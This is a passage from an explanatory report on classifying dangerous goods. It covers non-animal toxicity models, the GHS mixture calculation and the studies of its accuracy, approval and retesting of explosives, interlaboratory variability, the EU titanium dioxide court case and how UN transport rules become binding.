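A laboratory can also estimate toxicity without dosing animals. The largest effort of this kind is the Collaborative Acute Toxicity Modeling Suite (CATMoS), organized by a US government committee on alternatives to animal testing. *Free and open-source QSAR-ready workflow for automated standardization of chemical structures* reports that the organizers collected rat results for 11,992 chemicals and shared them with 35 research groups, which built 139 models to estimate toxicity from chemical structure. The models predicted the LD50, the EPA category,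 the GHS category, whether the LD50 was at most 50 mg/kg, and whether it was above 2,000 mg/kg. The groups ran them on 48,137 structures, including 3,000 chemicals that the organizers had held back to check the predictions.

The organizers then combined the models into one consensus model. *Workflow for predictive risk assessments of UVCBs* applied this model to industrial mixtures called metal naphthenates, and reports that its LD50 predictions are about as accurate as the variability of the animal studies allows. The model predicted LD50s between 2,000 and 9,011 mg/kg for the individual compounds. The only measurement available for comparison, 3,000 mg/kg for naphthenic acids as a whole, is within that range, but this is a weak check because the range is wide and nobody had tested the compounds separately.

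*SAR and QSAR modeling of a large collection of LD50 rat acute* describes other models built from the same rat database. These models also worked on chemicals outside the training data, and combining several gave better results than using one.

In a cell test, the laboratory exposes living cells to rising concentrations of a chemical to find the concentration that kills or damages half of them. The committee behind CATMoS evaluated such tests in 2006 as a way to choose the starting dose for an animal study. A better starting dose means fewer steps and animals. But cells in a dish have no heartbeat or breathing to stop, so a poison that works by paralysing the lungs may look harmless. A simple cell test would also miss the added toxicity when the liver can turn a mild chemical into a more toxic one.

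Regulators have accepted these methods mostly as supporting evidence. Under TG 423, the laboratory should consider the chemical's structure and any cell test results before it doses any rats. The tenth edition of the GHS allows an expert to estimate the toxicity of an untested ingredient from closely related chemicals, but warns that this takes a lot of technical information and a highly trained person. It still lists the rat as the preferred species for testing acute oral toxicity.

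The same edition goes much further for eye damage, giving criteria for several tests on cells or isolated tissue. Some of these tests can put a substance in the most severe category or rule out classification without a live animal. Eye damage is easier to reproduce in a dish because it happens mainly where the chemical touches the tissue, whereas a swallowed poison can act on almost any organ.

### How closely should a new method match the rat?

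Supporters of computer models often argue that a new method should not have to agree with animal tests more closely than animal tests agree with each other. Karmaus and colleagues similarly argue that the precision of the animal data limits the precision of any method that predicts the LD50.

The argument is right about single results. If a second rat study gives the same category about 60% of the time, a regulator who demands 90% agreement with one study would have to reject the rat test too. Even a model that predicted every chemical's true LD50 exactly would fail, because many of the results used to judge it would be in the wrong category.

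It is less convincing as a general limit. Random errors partly cancel out across thousands of chemicals, so a model might predict a chemical's typical LD50 better than a single study can measure it. For chemicals with many good studies, regulators can compare the prediction with the median result, which is more reliable than any single result, and could reasonably expect closer agreement.

A model's errors can also be worse than a rat study's, even if they are equally common. Results from repeated rat studies tend to scatter around a middle value, so another study can reveal an outlier. Rerunning a model gives the same answer, and the model may underestimate the toxicity of a whole family of chemicals missing from its training data. Data are scarcest for the strongest poisons. Only 53 of the 2,441 chemicals in the repeatability study had any result in Category 1.

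The consensus model has a balanced accuracy of 0.8 for the EPA's four categories, which can't be compared directly with the 60% for repeated rat studies. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to finding the chemicals that belong in a category and to excluding those that don't, so 0.8 does not mean that the model picks the right category 80% of the time.

To judge a model fairly, evaluators should therefore compare its predictions with the median of several studies where possible, and report separately how often it underestimates the hazard and for which chemicals. By this standard, a model could already be good enough to show that a substance has low toxicity, but a prediction near the 50 mg/kg limit would need more support.

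### What a rat's lethal dose leaves out

The LD50 does not measure how steeply deaths rise with the dose. Two chemicals can both have an LD50 of 400 mg/kg, although one kills almost no animals below 250 mg/kg and the other starts killing at 50 mg/kg. Sadasivan, Katsumi and colleagues (2021), in *John William Trevan’s Concept on Median Lethal Dose (LD50/LC50)*, argue that the LD50 also does not show the nature of the poisoning, so classifying chemicals by it "may have little relevance". That goes too far for transport, where emergency workers need a rough ranking of poisons. But it is a fair warning against treating the LD50 as a safe limit, since half the animals die at that dose and some die well below it.

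The test also covers only a short period after a single exposure. It can't show whether small daily doses cause cancer, or whether a person who survives will have permanent damage. The GHS has separate classes for those harms.

Rats are also imperfect substitutes for people. *Rodent LD50 Tests* reports that rodent values have generally been poor models for human toxicity, but that the median of several values correlates very well with human lethal doses. Some of the apparent difference between rodents and people may therefore come from unreliable individual tests. Even when the correlation across many chemicals is good, a few can be much more toxic to people than the rodent values predict.

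Methanol, for example, has an LD50 in rats above 5,000 mg/kg, which is too high even for Category 5. But people have died from less than 1,000 mg/kg, and survivors can go blind, because the human body breaks methanol down into a toxic acid that rats clear much faster. The transport rules therefore list toxicity as a subsidiary hazard, in addition to methanol's main classification as a flammable liquid.

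*Class 6, Division 6.1* (2012), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, defines a substance as poisonous if it is known to be toxic enough to people to be a hazard during transport. Classification relies on animal results only when there is not enough human data. Under the GHS, the classifier instead weighs human evidence, such as workplace records, accident databases and clinical reports, together with the animal results.

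Human evidence is better at showing that a substance is dangerous than that it is safe. A few well-documented poisonings can justify a stricter category, but an absence of reports may only mean that few people were exposed. Under the GHS, for example, a lack of eye damage incidents is not in itself a reason to leave a substance unclassified for that hazard.

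## Classifying mixtures by calculation

Most products on sale are mixtures, and the GHS does not require new tests to classify them. Under its tenth edition, the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023), the classifier works through three kinds of evidence in order:

1. Test data on the whole mixture, which decide the category if they exist.
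2. Test data on a similar mixture, through rules called bridging principles.
3. A calculation from the ingredients, for health and environmental hazards only.

For cancer, inherited genetic damage and harm to reproduction, the classifier first compares the concentration of each harmful ingredient with a cut-off value, because reliable studies of complete mixtures rarely exist for these hazards. Test data on the mixture can change the result only if they are conclusive.

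### Bridging from a similar mixture

The GHS has six bridging principles for acute toxicity.

| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Dilution | A weed killer tested in Category 3 stays in Category 3 when the manufacturer adds water |
| Batching | A test on one batch of floor cleaner also covers next month's batch from the same manufacturer, unless there is reason to think it differs significantly |
| Concentration of highly toxic mixtures | A Category 1 pesticide stays in Category 1 when the manufacturer raises the share of its Category 1 ingredients |
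| Interpolation within one category | If the 10% and 20% versions of a product both tested in Category 3, the 15% version is in Category 3 too |
| Substantially similar mixtures | A paint stripper keeps its category when the manufacturer replaces one solvent with the same amount of another from the same toxicity category |
| Aerosols | A tested insecticide keeps its categories for swallowing and skin contact in a spray can, if the propellant does not affect its toxicity; inhalation needs separate consideration |

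Under the dilution rule, a weed killer keeps its category no matter how much water the manufacturer adds. A company with a very weak product will therefore prefer the calculation, which the GHS allows as an alternative.

The rule on similar mixtures can be too lenient, because it treats two ingredients as equivalent if they are in the same category. Suppose a tested product is half harmless base and half a Category 3 solvent with an LD50 of 290 mg/kg. The product's LD50 should be about 580 mg/kg, which is in Category 4. A second solvent with an LD50 of 60 mg/kg is also in Category 3, so the manufacturer could swap it in and keep the Category 4 label. By calculation, the new product would have an LD50 of about 120 mg/kg and belong in Category 3.

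### The additivity formula

If there is no similar mixture to bridge from, the classifier calculates an acute toxicity estimate (ATE) for the mixture. An ingredient's ATE is its LD50 or a substitute for it. The formula is:

100 / ATEmix = sum of (Ci / ATEi)

Ci is the percentage of ingredient i in the mixture, and ATEi is its ATE. The classifier leaves out ingredients presumed harmless, such as water and sugar, and those that showed no acute toxicity at the top dose for Category 4.

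Take a mixture of 10% A, with an LD50 of 40 mg/kg, 20% B, with an LD50 of 500 mg/kg, and 70% non-toxic material:

100 / ATEmix = 10/40 + 20/500 = 0.29

The ATE is 100 / 0.29, or about 345 mg/kg, which is in Category 4. A dose of 345 mg/kg contains 34.5 mg/kg of A, which is 86% of A's LD50, and 69 mg/kg of B, which is 14% of B's. The formula gives the dose at which these shares add up to 100%.

If the manufacturer raises A to 12% and reduces the non-toxic material to match, the sum becomes 0.34 and the ATE falls to about 294 mg/kg. The mixture is now in Category 3 and needs a toxic label for transport, which it did not need before. The category changes when A reaches about 11.7%.

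The answer also depends on the accuracy of A's LD50. With the margin of error that Karmaus and colleagues found for rat studies, A's LD50 could be between about 23 and 70 mg/kg, and the original mixture's ATE between about 210 and 545 mg/kg.

Ingredients below 1% normally don't count unless the classifier has reason to think they still matter, which is most likely for ingredients in Categories 1 and 2. For example, a mixture with 0.5% of a poison whose LD50 is 1 mg/kg has an ATE of 200 mg/kg from that ingredient alone. Ignoring the ingredient because it is below 1% would miss that the mixture belongs in Category 3.

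### When data are missing

Often a supplier's data sheet gives an ingredient's category but not its LD50. The classifier then uses a default ATE.

| Category of ingredient | Swallowed (mg/kg) | On the skin (mg/kg) | Gas (parts per million) | Vapour (mg per litre) | Dust or mist (mg per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 700 | 3 | 0.5 |
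| 4 | 500 | 1,100 | 4,500 | 11 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 2,500 | No fixed figure | No fixed figure | No fixed figure |

The GHS describes these values as conservative, because they sit at or near the toxic end of each category. The effect on the example is large. If the classifier knows only that A is in Category 2, A's ATE is 5 instead of 40:

100 / ATEmix = 10/5 + 20/500 = 2.04

The ATE is about 49 mg/kg, which puts the mixture in Category 2. Its composition is unchanged, but it goes from having no toxic label in transport to being in packing group II. A single study showing that A's LD50 is 40 mg/kg would return the mixture to Category 4, and the manufacturer could use the same figure for every other product that contains A. The manufacturer might be able to get the LD50 simply by asking the supplier.

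The defaults for Categories 3 and 4 are less strict. For example, an ingredient with an LD50 of 60 mg/kg is in Category 3, where the default is 100 mg/kg, so a company that knows only the category calculates a lower toxicity for the mixture than one that knows the LD50.

The incentive also fails when there is no information about an ingredient, even from human poisonings or related chemicals. If such ingredients make up 10% of the mixture or less, the classifier applies the ordinary formula to the rest. With no information on A, the example mixture has an ATE of 100 / (20/500), or 2,500 mg/kg, which puts it in Category 5.

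| What the classifier knows about A, at 10% of the mixture | ATE of the mixture (mg/kg) | Category |
|---|---|---|
| LD50 of 40 mg/kg | 345 | 4 |
| Category 2 only | 49 | 2 |
| Nothing | 2,500 | 5 |

Having no acute toxicity data on 10% of the mixture therefore gives the mildest of the three categories. The manufacturer must state that 10% of the mixture is of unknown acute toxicity, but the competent authority can let the manufacturer choose whether to put this on the label or only on the safety data sheet, which fewer people read.

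Above 10%, the classifier has to correct the formula:

(100 − percentage unknown) / ATEmix = sum of (Ci / ATEi)

Suppose the data for A and B are complete, but 15% of the mixture is an untested dye. The ATE is then 85 / 0.29, or about 293 mg/kg, so the mixture moves from Category 4 to Category 3. The correction is equivalent to assuming that the dye has the same toxicity as the whole mixture. That is a reasonable guess for a dye but could greatly underestimate the toxicity of a pesticide ingredient.

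### How often the calculation matches the animal test

Pesticides provide most of the evidence on accuracy, because many regulators require animal tests on the finished product as well as on its ingredients. *Performance of the GHS Mixtures Equation for Predicting Acute Oral Toxicity* (Hamm, Allen and colleagues, 2021) compared calculated and tested categories for 620 agricultural products and 51 antimicrobial cleaning products from eight companies.

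| Category in the animal test | Products | Calculation agreed | Calculation too mild | Calculation too severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 50 | 10 | 36 | 4 |
| 4 | 236 | 134 | 85 | 17 |
| 5 or unclassified | 381 | 337 | Not possible | 44 |
| All | 671 | 484 | 122 | 65 |

Overall agreement was 72%, but putting every product in the bottom row without any calculation would have given 57%. Agreement for the cleaning products was 98%, mainly because 49 of the 51 were in that row.

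For transport, the important line is between Categories 3 and 4. The animal tests put 54 products in Category 3 or a more toxic category, and the calculation put only 18 of those above the line. The real shortfall may be smaller, because the team recorded any result reported as a range at its lowest value (300 mg/kg for "300 to 2,000", for example), so some products counted in Category 3 may belong in Category 4. The team also points out that a second animal test might have produced similar disagreements. That can explain only part of the gap, because repeated rat studies of Category 3 chemicals gave a milder category only 31% of the time, compared with 72% for the calculation here.

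European regulators found errors in the same direction. In *A comparative assessment of the CLP calculation method and in vivo testing* (2018), Kurth, Wend and colleagues examined pesticide products for Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment. (CLP is the EU law that applies the GHS.) The calculation underestimated the toxicity of about 45% of the products that animal tests had classified as harmful when swallowed or inhaled. It also underestimated skin irritation in 22% of products and eye irritation in 6%.

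*Application of the calculation method in regulatory risk assessment* (Coja and Wend, 2017) presented the institute's earlier pilot study. For toxicity when swallowed, the calculated classification matched the test result for 48% of products, was too mild for 42% and was too severe for 10%. The pilot included only products that had tested as harmful, which is the right group for measuring missed hazards but can't show how often the calculation correctly classifies a harmless product as harmless.

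Manufacturers are more interested in that second question. Corvaro, Gehen and colleagues (2016), in *GHS additivity formula*, studied 225 agricultural formulations, and their full title calls the formula a "true replacement" for animal tests. More than three quarters of the formulations had an oral LD50 above 2,000 mg/kg. Settivari (2019), in *Calculating the toxicity of plant protection products*, a presentation from DowDuPont's agriculture division, describes the research as an in-house study and suggests that using the formula to identify low-toxicity products could reduce animal testing by up to 95%.

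The two sides mostly measure different things. *Comparative cytotoxicity of plant protection products and their active ingredients* (Adler-Flindt and Martin, 2019) reports both figures for one set of products. The calculation was right for 80% of them but missed 31% of those that needed a classification. When most products are mild, a method can miss many of the harmful ones and still score well overall.

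In the results from Hamm and colleagues, the formula put 432 products in Category 5 or left them unclassified. The animal test gave the same result for 337 of these, but put 85 in Category 4 and 10 in Category 3. A calculated finding of no serious hazard is therefore wrong fairly often, but rarely by enough for a toxic product to be shipped without its label. There is much less evidence on strong poisons, since only four products tested in Category 2 and none in Category 1. Hamm and colleagues say they could not fully assess whether the formula underestimates the toxicity of the more toxic products.

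Regulators differ on how they treat this evidence. Settivari reports that the EU, Australia and New Zealand accepted the calculation for pesticides in 2019, although some EU members still preferred animal studies, and that Brazil and many Asian countries did not accept it. A company that sells worldwide may therefore still have to run the animal test. In the United States, EPA began a trial of the formula in December 2016, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Announces Start of Voluntary Pilot Program to Reduce Animal Testing*. On its page *Mixtures Equation Pilot Program to Reduce Animal Testing*, last updated in March 2026, EPA still asks companies to send the calculation together with the animal data.

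### When toxicity does not add up

The formula assumes that each ingredient does the same harm in the mixture as it does alone. This assumption fails if one ingredient makes another more dangerous, for example by blocking the enzyme that breaks it down. The GHS requires the classifier to consider any available information about such synergy. The opposite effect, in which one ingredient protects against another, can justify a less severe category only if there are enough data. It is sensible to require stronger evidence for a less severe category, but the calculation can still understate the hazard if the ingredients have a synergy that nobody has discovered.

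Absorption is probably a more common problem. Pesticides contain solvents and surfactants that help the active ingredient spread and stick, and that may also help it pass through the gut wall. Coja gives the example of a substance whose LD50 in rat studies was 31 mg/kg in peanut oil, 87 in corn oil and 200 in another vegetable oil, but above 5,000 when it was suspended in 1% methylcellulose, a thickener. A classifier who takes the last figure from a data sheet would leave the substance out of the calculation, even if the product dissolves it in oil.

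The German pilot included a product that may have had this problem. Its main ingredients all had LD50s above 2,000 mg/kg, and its calculated ATE was 60,000. The animal test put it in Category 3, so the calculated value was at least 200 times too high. The institute concluded that some of the data were unreliable, so the error may have come from an ingredient's data sheet rather than the formula. In either case, the calculation would not have alerted the classifier to the error.

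For skin damage, the GHS uses a simpler sum. A mixture is corrosive if its corrosive ingredients total at least 5%, and an irritant if they total between 1% and 5%. But many acids, bases and surfactants can damage skin at concentrations below 1%. For strong acids and bases, the classifier therefore uses the pH of the whole mixture, which is easy to measure. A mixture with a pH of 2 or below, or 11.5 or above, is generally classified as corrosive.

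### Why explosive properties need a test

Adding up the hazards of the ingredients would be much more dangerous for explosives. Fuel oil is not an explosive, and ordinary ammonium nitrate prills leave the explosives class after test series 2, so the sum of their explosive properties would be zero. Mixed together, they make a blasting agent. The explosion comes from the reaction between the two and depends on how closely they are mixed as well as on the amount of each.

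Dilution also affects toxicity and explosivity differently. Halving the concentration of a poison in a harmless liquid roughly doubles the lethal dose. PETN, however, stops detonating in the UN gap test at between four and nine parts lactose to one part PETN, and averaging the properties of the two substances would not predict that point.

A list of ingredients also contains no information about the packaging, which can change an explosive's division.

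## Approval, retesting and disputes over a classification

A company can classify most mixtures itself and start shipping them, but a new explosive generally needs approval from a competent authority first. The United Nations Manual calls both the company and the authority "classifiers", because the rules on who decides differ between sectors. Even when the authority decides, most of its evidence comes from the applicant, who has a strong interest in the result.

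### From the laboratory to an approval

Suppose a company has designed a new detonator and a box that should qualify it for 1.4S. In Great Britain, the company arranges the tests itself and then applies to HSE, the competent authority for civilian explosives. HSE suggests that the company invite HSE staff to watch the tests, particularly series 6 and 8. The company then sends test reports, photographs and video to HSE, which checks them against the UN criteria.

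For series 6, the file should also show what the site, screens and packages looked like after the test. Marker posts in the video help HSE judge how far debris or flames travelled. HSE's *Frequently asked questions* adds that the video should show any marks on the witness screens before the fire, so that nobody mistakes them for damage from the test. The company may edit the video to make it easier to watch, but should keep an unedited copy. If the company needs to depart from the Manual, it should get HSE's agreement before the test.

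In the United States, a government-approved laboratory examines the detonator and recommends a shipping name, division and compatibility group. The company sends the laboratory's report to the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the part of the Department of Transportation that regulates dangerous goods. If PHMSA agrees, it approves the detonator in writing and assigns it an "EX number" that inspectors can use to trace the approval.

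In Germany, the competent authority for civilian explosives is BAM, which also has its own test laboratories.

In Britain and the United States, the applicant normally chooses and pays the laboratory, so a laboratory that often reports unfavourable results may lose customers. US regulations bar approved laboratories from making or selling explosives, or depending financially on companies that do. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the applicant still pays the fee. When BAM does both the testing and the approval, an applicant has less opportunity to look for a lenient laboratory, but fewer outsiders are in a position to notice a mistake by BAM.

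The Manual's reporting rules help an authority judge a report from a laboratory it doesn't know. The laboratory must describe and explain any departure from the prescribed conditions. The sample must be representative of the product, and the report should give the content of active ingredients to within 2%. For articles, the model report form also includes the lot number and date of manufacture.

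### Classification by analogy

An applicant can sometimes avoid testing by showing that its product closely resembles one that a laboratory has already tested. Apart from changes in packaging, HSE considers testing most appropriate when the explosive is new or has no tested equivalent. A company that only changes the colour of a detonator's wires would therefore have a good case for classification by analogy.

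The Manual allows the competent authority to waive the tests for group S in the same way, but only if the analogy relies on test results for a comparable article. This should prevent small differences from adding up along a chain in which product C gets its classification from product B, which got it from product A.

Deciding which differences matter is difficult. An applicant that compares only the weight of explosive can miss an important difference, as the experiments with zinc and steel shaped charges showed.

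### A separate route for consumer fireworks

Since 2013, the United States has let manufacturers of 1.4G consumer fireworks apply to a private Fireworks Certification Agency approved by PHMSA, which is quicker than applying to PHMSA itself. The agency checks the firework's design and chemical composition against an industry standard. The firework must also withstand 48 hours at 75 °C. If it meets the requirements, the agency issues an "FC number" in place of an EX number. Display fireworks still need PHMSA's approval.

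The certification agency must be independent of fireworks manufacturers and importers, but it earns its income from applicants. Certification doesn't require a bonfire test of the packaged fireworks, so it relies on the industry standard to keep more powerful products out of 1.4G.

The European Union requires an independent body to assess consumer fireworks before they go on sale. That assessment covers safety in use but does not assign a transport division, so an importer needs a separate transport classification.

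### Can a company keep testing until it passes?

Under the UN Manual, a company may try again after a failure, but it is usually expected to change something first. The manufacturer may modify or repackage an article that fails series 4 and then resubmit it, and the same applies to a substance that fails the series 3 heat test. Varying the tests themselves is harder, at least in series 5 to 7, where the classifier must be ready to justify any change internationally.

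This gives manufacturers a legitimate way to improve a product. If a detonator sets off its neighbours, for example, thicker dividers may solve the problem.

The rules are weaker against a company that repeats a test on an unchanged product and reports only the best result. Suppose a borderline substance detonates in half of all UN gap test trials. Because the more severe of two trials counts, it has a 25% chance of passing one complete test. If the company commissions four tests and hides the failures, its chance of getting at least one pass is:

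1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68, or 68%

If the most severe result from all four tests counted, the chance of passing would be only 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%.

To prevent this, the Manual instructs the classifier to document "all relevant tests which have been done" and to give the information to the authorities if they require it. A company that hid three failures would break this rule, but to catch it, the authority would have to suspect that the other tests existed. These rules don't limit the number of attempts or require a company to notify the authority before testing. HSE's offer to watch the tests helps only if the company accepts it.

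Cost discourages repeat testing more for the bonfire test than for the cheaper tests on small samples. Registering every test in advance would be a more reliable safeguard, because missing reports could then be spotted.

### One sample, many laboratories

A company could also get a better result by chance, simply by choosing a different laboratory. BAM set up a centre called CEQAT-DGHS in 2007 to find out how much laboratories disagree. It runs the centre with PTB, Germany's national measurement institute, and QuoData, a statistics company. They send samples of the same material to several laboratories and compare the results. BAM's *Centre for Quality Assurance* lists trials of these methods:

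| Property | Method | Trial dates |
|---|---|---|
| Oxidizing solids | UN test O.1 | 2005–2006, 2009–2011 |
| Flammable gas on contact with water | UN test N.5 | 2007 |
| Oxidizing liquids | UN test O.2 | 2009–2010 |
| Spontaneous ignition of dust | EN 15188 | 2010–2011, 2015–2016, 2023 |
| Sensitivity to impact | Fallhammer, under EU method A.14 | 2011 |
| Auto-ignition of gases and vapours | EN 14522 | 2012–2013 |
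| Sustained burning of liquids | UN test L.2 | 2015–2016 |

About 90 laboratories had expressed interest by 2019, but individual trials are much smaller. *Evaluation of the interlaboratory test on the method UN O.2 / EC A.21* (Antoni, Kunath and colleagues, 2011) lists 11 participants in the trial for oxidizing liquids, nine of which submitted data.

Lüth, Frost and colleagues (2019), in *CEQAT-DGHS Interlaboratory Test Programme for Chemical Safety*, report significant differences between laboratories in every trial. For some methods, they considered the spread of results intolerable even among laboratories that had followed the published instructions. Results often formed several clusters, which random error alone would not explain. They blamed vague instructions and too much freedom in how laboratories could run the tests.

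In the auto-ignition trial, laboratories measured the temperature at which a vapour catches fire without a spark or flame. The margin of uncertainty was ±15.8 °C for acetone and ±5.0 °C for heptane, a component of petrol, so a laboratory can't assume that a method is equally reliable for every chemical. These margins exclude results from laboratories that didn't follow the method, so the spread among ordinary test reports could be wider.

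Many laboratories made basic errors. In the 2015–2016 dust trial, the organizers checked data from 12 laboratories for 17 types of fault, some of which overlapped. Every laboratory had at least two faults, and one had 12. Nine had miscalculated the sample's density, and two had not calibrated their complete temperature measuring system. Lüth and colleagues warn that long experience does not guarantee correct results.

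In the test for oxidizing liquids, errors can also come from the reference mixtures. The laboratory mixes the liquid with cellulose, heats the mixture in a closed vessel and times the rise in pressure. It then compares this time with the times for reference mixtures that represent the three packing groups. A badly prepared reference mixture can put the liquid in the wrong packing group even if the technician tested the liquid correctly. Antoni and colleagues therefore examined details such as the cellulose's supplier and moisture content, and tried a modified mixing procedure.

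The same difficulty affects the older test for oxidizing solids, which compares burning times with those of reference mixtures. According to Antoni, Kunath and colleagues (2010), an expert working group designed the 2005–2006 trial partly to find out whether this approach was suitable. The third trial used three solids: calcium peroxide, sodium nitrate and sodium perborate monohydrate. Its report, *Evaluation of the 3rd Round Robin on Solid Oxidizer Test (UN O.1)*, has authors from Solvay Chemicals, BAM and QuoData, so a manufacturer helped assess a test that regulators apply to its industry.

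### How often the class would change

Lüth and colleagues report that some of the differences would have led to different classifications, but they do not say how often. A single percentage would be misleading, because the chance of an error depends mainly on how close the substance is to a limit.

*CEQAT-DGHS interlaboratory tests for chemical safety* (Lüth, Uhlig and colleagues, 2021) uses a "Shark profile", a graph of the probability of a wrong classification for each possible true value. As an example, suppose that results from different laboratories follow a normal distribution around the true value.

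| Distance of the true value from the limit | Chance that one laboratory gets the wrong class |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One standard deviation | 16% |
| Two standard deviations | 2% |

In the auto-ignition trial, the standard deviation for acetone was 7.9 °C. With the same spread, about one laboratory in six would measure a liquid as below a limit when its true value was 7.9 °C above it. The real risk could be higher or lower when the results form several clusters.

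The team wants laboratories to report their measurement uncertainty and, where possible, the probability of a wrong classification. This would help an authority identify cases that need a second test. It would not determine how to classify a borderline substance, so the rules would also need to specify whether uncertainty counts for or against the applicant.

BAM keeps the results anonymous but gives each participant a certificate and a code that identifies its own data. Anonymity probably encourages weaker laboratories to take part. However, an authority can't look up whether a particular laboratory was an outlier, though it could ask the laboratory for its certificate.

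For explosives, the trials include the Fallhammer but none of the series 6 tests on complete packages, which usually determine the division. Repeating those tests in a dozen laboratories would be expensive and dangerous. Authorities therefore have less evidence about the repeatability of a bonfire test than of a test on a small sample of oxidizer.

### After a refusal

When PHMSA refuses an approval, the applicant can ask the official in charge of hazardous materials safety to reconsider. The request must arrive within 20 days of the applicant receiving the decision and must identify any errors of fact or law. An applicant that submits new information must explain why it didn't do so earlier. If the official also refuses, the applicant has 30 days to appeal to the head of PHMSA, whose decision is final within the agency. The applicant can then go to a federal court of appeals.

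The first stage helps correct a clear mistake, such as a misread test report, but it sends the dispute back to the office that refused the application. A court can review the decision more independently, but it will normally accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. An applicant with a weak test result may therefore do better to redesign the package and apply again.

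PHMSA can also change, suspend or end an existing approval, for example if the application contained false information. A classification can change without any dishonesty, as when Canada reclassified shaped charges after finding a hazard that the older tests had missed.

Older classifications can be hard to check because the records have disappeared. The US Department of Defense's (1998) procedure for military explosives allowed a classification to go forward for approval without surviving test results if nobody had reason to doubt it. If someone doubted the classification of an item that had not gone through the current procedure, the responsible branch had to verify it. This avoided a great deal of testing but relied on someone noticing a problem.

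Under the same procedure, the original classification of old ammunition found on military land no longer applied, even if experts could identify the ammunition, because the explosive might have deteriorated. Unidentified items had to be handled and stored as Division 1.1.

### When another country has approved the explosive

According to the UN Manual, competent authorities normally give "due consideration" to each other's test results and classifications. This does not oblige them to agree. The United States, for example, can accept a foreign approval, but PHMSA must first acknowledge it in writing, and copies of the approval and the acknowledgment must accompany each shipment.

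Recognition is more automatic under ADR, the international agreement on road transport that most European countries follow. For fireworks, an approval from one ADR country is enough for transport through the others. If the fireworks come from a country outside ADR, such as China, the importer needs an approval from an ADR country before the road journey starts.

The transport document must name the country that approved the classification and give a reference. In ADR's examples, "GB/HSE123456" means that HSE approved the classification in Great Britain, and "D/BAM1234" means that BAM approved it in Germany. The certificate does not have to travel with the fireworks, but the consignor must be able to produce it for the carrier or the authorities.

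An inspector who doubts a reference can ask for the certificate and check it with the issuing authority. This will expose an invented reference, but not a genuine certificate that relied on a poor test. Before approving a default classification, an ADR authority can ask for series 6 results. After approval, an authority elsewhere may have to persuade the approving authority to review the file.

Mutual recognition saves manufacturers from repeating expensive tests in every country. It also gives them a reason to apply to the least demanding authority, whose decision other countries then have to accept.

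### The titanium dioxide case

Disputes can also go to court when an authority classifies a substance for everyone who sells it. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in products such as paint and plastics. In 2016 France proposed that the European Union classify it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. In 2017 the European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment supported a milder category, suspected carcinogen. The European Commission adopted that classification, effective October 2021, for certain powders containing at least 1% of particles no more than 10 micrometres across.

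Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment challenged the decision. Much of the case concerned a 1995 study in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing titanium dioxide for two years. Very high doses of dust can overwhelm the cells that clear particles from the lungs, and tumours that appear only at such doses may be weak evidence of a risk at normal exposure. The committee therefore had to estimate how much of the cells' capacity the particles had filled.

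The committee calculated the particles' volume by dividing their mass by the density of individual particles, 4.3 grams per cubic centimetre. But the tiny particles in the study tended to clump together, and gaps in the clumps made them less dense, so the same mass took up more space. The committee could therefore have underestimated the overload.

In November 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification for two reasons. It found that the committee had made a manifest error in assessing the study, because it had not accounted for the density of the clumps. It also ruled that the classification did not concern an intrinsic property of titanium dioxide, since the suspected cancer hazard arose only when particles of a certain size and form built up in the lungs in sufficient quantity.

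France and the Commission appealed, but the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025. The failure to consider all relevant factors in the rat study was enough to justify the annulment.

The courts reviewed whether the authorities had considered the relevant evidence and applied the law correctly, not whether titanium dioxide causes cancer. This distinction can be hard to maintain, because the judges had to understand a calculation about particles in rats' lungs to decide whether the committee had left out something important. Critics can reasonably worry that judges will replace scientific judgements with their own, but without some review of the science, an authority could defend almost any error by calling it expert judgement.

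The General Court's second reason could have wider consequences if later courts follow it. Many hazards depend partly on physical form, and a strict reading of "intrinsic" could make it hard to classify a dust differently from a solid block of the same material.

The annulment removed the EU-wide classification but did not establish that the powder is safe. Companies still have to assess the available evidence and classify their own products. The authorities could also propose a new classification based on a better analysis of the rat study.

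## How UN recommendations become binding transport rules

The Model Regulations gain legal force only through treaties and national laws, and governments do not all adopt the same edition at the same time.

### The two-year cycle

A change usually starts as a paper from a government or an observer. Observers, which include trade associations such as the Institute of Makers of Explosives, can argue for their papers but cannot vote. The Sub-Committee debates papers at four sessions over two years and often sends difficult ones to a working group. In December of the second year, the full committee adopts all the agreed changes at once.

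The UN Economic and Social Council asks the secretariat to publish the recommendations as a new edition. The draft resolution that the UN committee sent to the Council in 2025 only "invites" governments to take them into account.

Separate bodies adapt the new edition to each mode of transport. ICAO adds quantity limits for aircraft, for example, and IMO adds rules on where to stow goods in a ship. Their versions take effect about two years after the UN committee's decision. PHMSA, the US regulator, says the edition under discussion in 2025 and 2026 may apply from 1 January 2029. A company that proposed a change in the summer of 2025 could wait three and a half years before anyone had to follow it.

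### Which texts bind, and on whom

The table shows the versions based on the 23rd edition of the Model Regulations, with the UN's figures for membership.

| Text | Mode | Legal basis | Who has to apply it | Mandatory from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | Road | A treaty of its own | 54 parties | 1 January 2025 |
| RID | Rail | Appendix to the Convention concerning International Carriage by Rail | 46 parties | 1 January 2025 |
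| ADN | Inland waterways | A treaty of its own | 18 parties | 1 January 2025 |
| IMDG Code | Sea | International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) | 167 parties | 1 January 2026 |
| ICAO Technical Instructions | Air | Convention on International Civil Aviation | 193 parties | 1 January 2025 |

Treaties bind governments, so a shipper's duty to follow these rules normally comes from national law. ADR, RID and ADN cover international journeys. EU law extends them to domestic traffic, so a truck from Lyon to Paris follows the same rules as one from Lyon to Milan. Member states had until 30 June 2025 to apply the 2025 versions.

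The UN recommendations are updated every two years, and the changes can become binding without governments signing a new treaty. Under ADR, a change to the technical annexes is accepted automatically unless at least five parties object within three months. SOLAS has a similar procedure with a different threshold. A recommendation can therefore become binding on a country that never voted for it, unless enough others object.

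### IATA's manual and the variations

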